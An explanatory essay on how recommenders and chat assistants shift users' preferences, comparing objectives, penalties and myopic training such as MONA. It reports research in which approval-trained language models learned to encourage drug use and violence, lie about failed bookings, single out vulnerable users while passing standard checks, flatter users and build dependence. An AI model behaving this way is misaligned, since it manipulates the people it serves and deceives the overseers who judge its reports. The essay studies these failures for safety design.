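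The researchers assumed that people come to like what they see, so their simulation can't show how large the effect is in real users. It does show that a system can keep much of its influence on users' opinions after losing the incentive to change them. Path-specific objectives therefore protect people only if their opinions are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. The paper points out that earlier methods of this kind, including default-policy designs, implicitly rely on the same stability assumption.

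### Users compared with how they would have changed anyway

Designers can penalise the influence instead of removing the incentive. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first had to decide how users would have changed without the system. Ideally, they would have observed people who could see all the available content and choose freely. Since no such people exist, they took people who receive random recommendations as the baseline, and called the resulting changes "natural" preference shifts.

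They trained a neural network on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, so that it could predict how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had yet deployed. The simulated users chose more predictably if their tastes moved to certain regions, which gave a far-sighted recommender a reason to move them there. The researchers then scored recommenders by how much users would value the chosen items according to their present tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. The penalised recommenders trained on all three scores with equal weight:

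| Recommender | Present tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

In this simulation, the ordinary far-sighted recommender did best with the users it had changed, but what it showed them was worthless by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender had no long-term incentive to change users, yet it still moved them in the same direction, though less far. Making the recommender short-sighted raised the score for initial tastes by about 2 points, while penalising the far-sighted one for its influence raised it by about 6.

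The penalty needs a good model of users. When Carroll and colleagues used a learned model of users to train the far-sighted recommender without the penalty, its total across the three scores was 7.17 under that model, but its true total was 3.36. The penalised recommender still ranked higher under the learned model, which is what a designer most needs, but the unpenalised one looked much less harmful than it was.

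Random recommendations are also a doubtful stand-in for having no recommender. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely, even random ones. It also studies users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences. These users would make a system's influence look smaller than it is for everyone else.

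Recording users' tastes at the start has its own problem, because on a real platform most people have already used an earlier version of the system. "Before contact" then means before contact with the latest version, and the effects of earlier versions are part of the history that the actual and counterfactual users share. The system's estimate of what people wanted may also be wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a category rarely shows them items from it, so the person has few chances to reveal the interest and the mistake persists. Designers who froze that estimate as the user's original preference would make the mistake permanent.

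Researchers have occasionally come close to creating a switch-off event on a real platform. *Constructive Alignment* describes a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which people lost access to Facebook. They consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This is much better evidence than a simulation, since the people were real and chance determined who lost access. But they already used Facebook, so the branch point came late. The study could measure Facebook's continuing effect on them, but not what they would have thought if they had never joined.

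### Eight ways of choosing whose wishes count

Even a perfect model of users would not determine which of their wishes the system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, published in 2024 by Micah Carroll with several of the same colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks for fast food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that works better than nagging. Alice would then be truly satisfied, with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

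The paper compares eight objectives:

| What the AI serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Wishes at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final wishes | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial wishes | People can't change their minds, and may come to hate the result |
| Wishes people would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those wishes, and may still change them |
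| Wishes at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the AI | The AI can often do nothing |
| Wishes at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
| One set of wishes that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still lead people away from it |
| Only what every version of the person prefers to having no AI | The AI can often do nothing |

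The fourth objective is closest to Armstrong's design, but it doesn't help the would-be poet. He would have kept his ambition without the AI, so the AI still encourages him. It can't affect its target and gains nothing by changing what he wants, but it still changes him.

Far-sightedness makes the first objective worse. The paper proves that, in a class of simple cases with two possible sets of wishes, a sufficiently far-sighted AI will change people if they would rate it higher on average after being changed than they ever would unchanged.

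All of this evidence comes from toy examples. One failure proves that an objective isn't safe everywhere, but it doesn't show how often the objective would fail in practice. The comparison also assumes that the AI knows people's wishes and how they change, so better data wouldn't remove the conflicts.

*Constructive Alignment* responds by giving up neutrality as a goal. It proposes that an AI should try to improve people's well-being within limits on how far it may shift their preferences and beliefs, and on how much conflict it may create between their short-term wants and deeper commitments. It also limits regret, which people assess by judging the whole course of events by the preferences they end up with. That test has the same weakness as serving final wishes, because Alice would pass it. The proposal therefore depends heavily on its other limits, and someone still has to decide how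 strict they should be.

### Chat assistants trained on approval

Chat assistants can influence people more directly than a list of recommended posts can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The training optimized only one or two messages ahead. Within a few rounds, models that were almost entirely well-behaved at first learned to encourage drug use and violence, or to claim that they had booked a flight when the booking had failed.

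They also learned whom to manipulate. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations helped more, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of making them.

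Judging the assistant by what users wanted on arrival would probably fix only some of this. In one task, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant leaves out the risks, the user enjoys the experience, and the assistant gets better ratings for the rest of the conversation. It would gain nothing from this if the ratings reflected what the user wanted before its first message. But in the therapy task, vulnerable users already want encouragement when they arrive, so scoring the assistant by their initial wishes would reward it for the same harmful answers.

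Those experiments used simulated users, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The team first found that 11 leading models of the time endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Then 800 participants each talked to a flattering or non-flattering chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. After eight rounds, those with the flattering chatbot scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they thought they were, and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

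A developer who asked these people for feedback afterwards would therefore reward the chatbot that had distorted their judgement. The study compared two chatbots and had no group that used neither, so it doesn't show how far the more honest chatbot moved people. It also measured intentions right after a single conversation, and some of the effect may fade.

A natural remedy is to stop an assistant from planning ahead. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to optimize only for the current step and relies on an overseer's approval to account for longer-term considerations. The paper proves that this agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has one over all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to control the state its current action produces and the approval it receives for that action. So it has no reason to influence a user now for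 the sake of rewards next month, but it may still have a reason to flatter the user now, and the flattering chatbot earned its better ratings within one conversation.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models what happens when the assistant does look ahead. In each round, the assistant can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more dependent. Dependent users give more approval for the same answer, so making them dependent now earns the assistant more approval later. On a scale from 0 to 1, the assistant builds its influence up to a level that depends on its patience: one-third for a patience of 0.6, eight-ninths for 0.9, and about 0.99 for 0.99. A cap on influence doesn't remove the incentive if it leaves room for another round of increasing dependence.

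### When the AI gains nothing

Suppose designers have removed every incentive for a recommender to influence its users, but the users' opinions still shift during their first months with it. If these users later decide what a more powerful AI should do, the shift is part of the shared history and so becomes part of the target. People disagree about whether the design has then failed.

Those who think it hasn't can point out that nobody forms opinions without outside influence, such as from books and neighbours. Rules that forbid an AI to change people also tend to forbid it to do anything. The mathematics doesn't identify which changes are bad, either. Someone who dreads exercise until they are fit and then loves it could give exercise the same ratings that Bob gives conspiracy theories, and most people would welcome that change.

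On this view, the danger is an AI that searches for ways to change people. It gets better at this as it becomes more capable, and it has reasons to hide what it is doing and to resist correction. An AI that gains nothing from the change has none of these reasons, so people who notice a harmful side effect can fix it without the AI resisting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) supports this distinction by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* compares a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since most people can think critically while others push them in many directions.

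Those who think the design has failed can reply that it was meant to find out what people would want if the AI hadn't shaped them, and that if the AI shaped them first, the answer is wrong by the same amount whatever its motive. Side effects can also be systematic. The same paper describes a hypothetical case in which the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A recommender that aims only to be interesting would then radicalise people reliably, and more effectively as its predictions improved. It may also push millions of people in the same direction, which neighbours and books rarely do.

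Unused influence can be harmful too. In the model of the dependent user, an assistant that merely repeats the user's own view leaves them exactly as well off as they would be alone. But their worst-case outcome falls from 1 to 1 − ε, where ε is the influence the assistant has gained. A later version of the assistant, or a new owner, could use that influence.

For recommenders and chat assistants, the second answer seems more persuasive. Their side effects come from the same accuracy and agreeableness that make people use them, so these effects are unlikely to cancel out. Tolerating side effects is easier to justify when an AI has only brief contact with people before the branch point, or when many independent sources compete for people's attention. A platform could test which situation it is in by keeping a random group of new users off the repaired system for a year and comparing their opinions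 with everyone else's. If the two groups differed widely, the platform's designers could no longer assume that people's opinions are stable.
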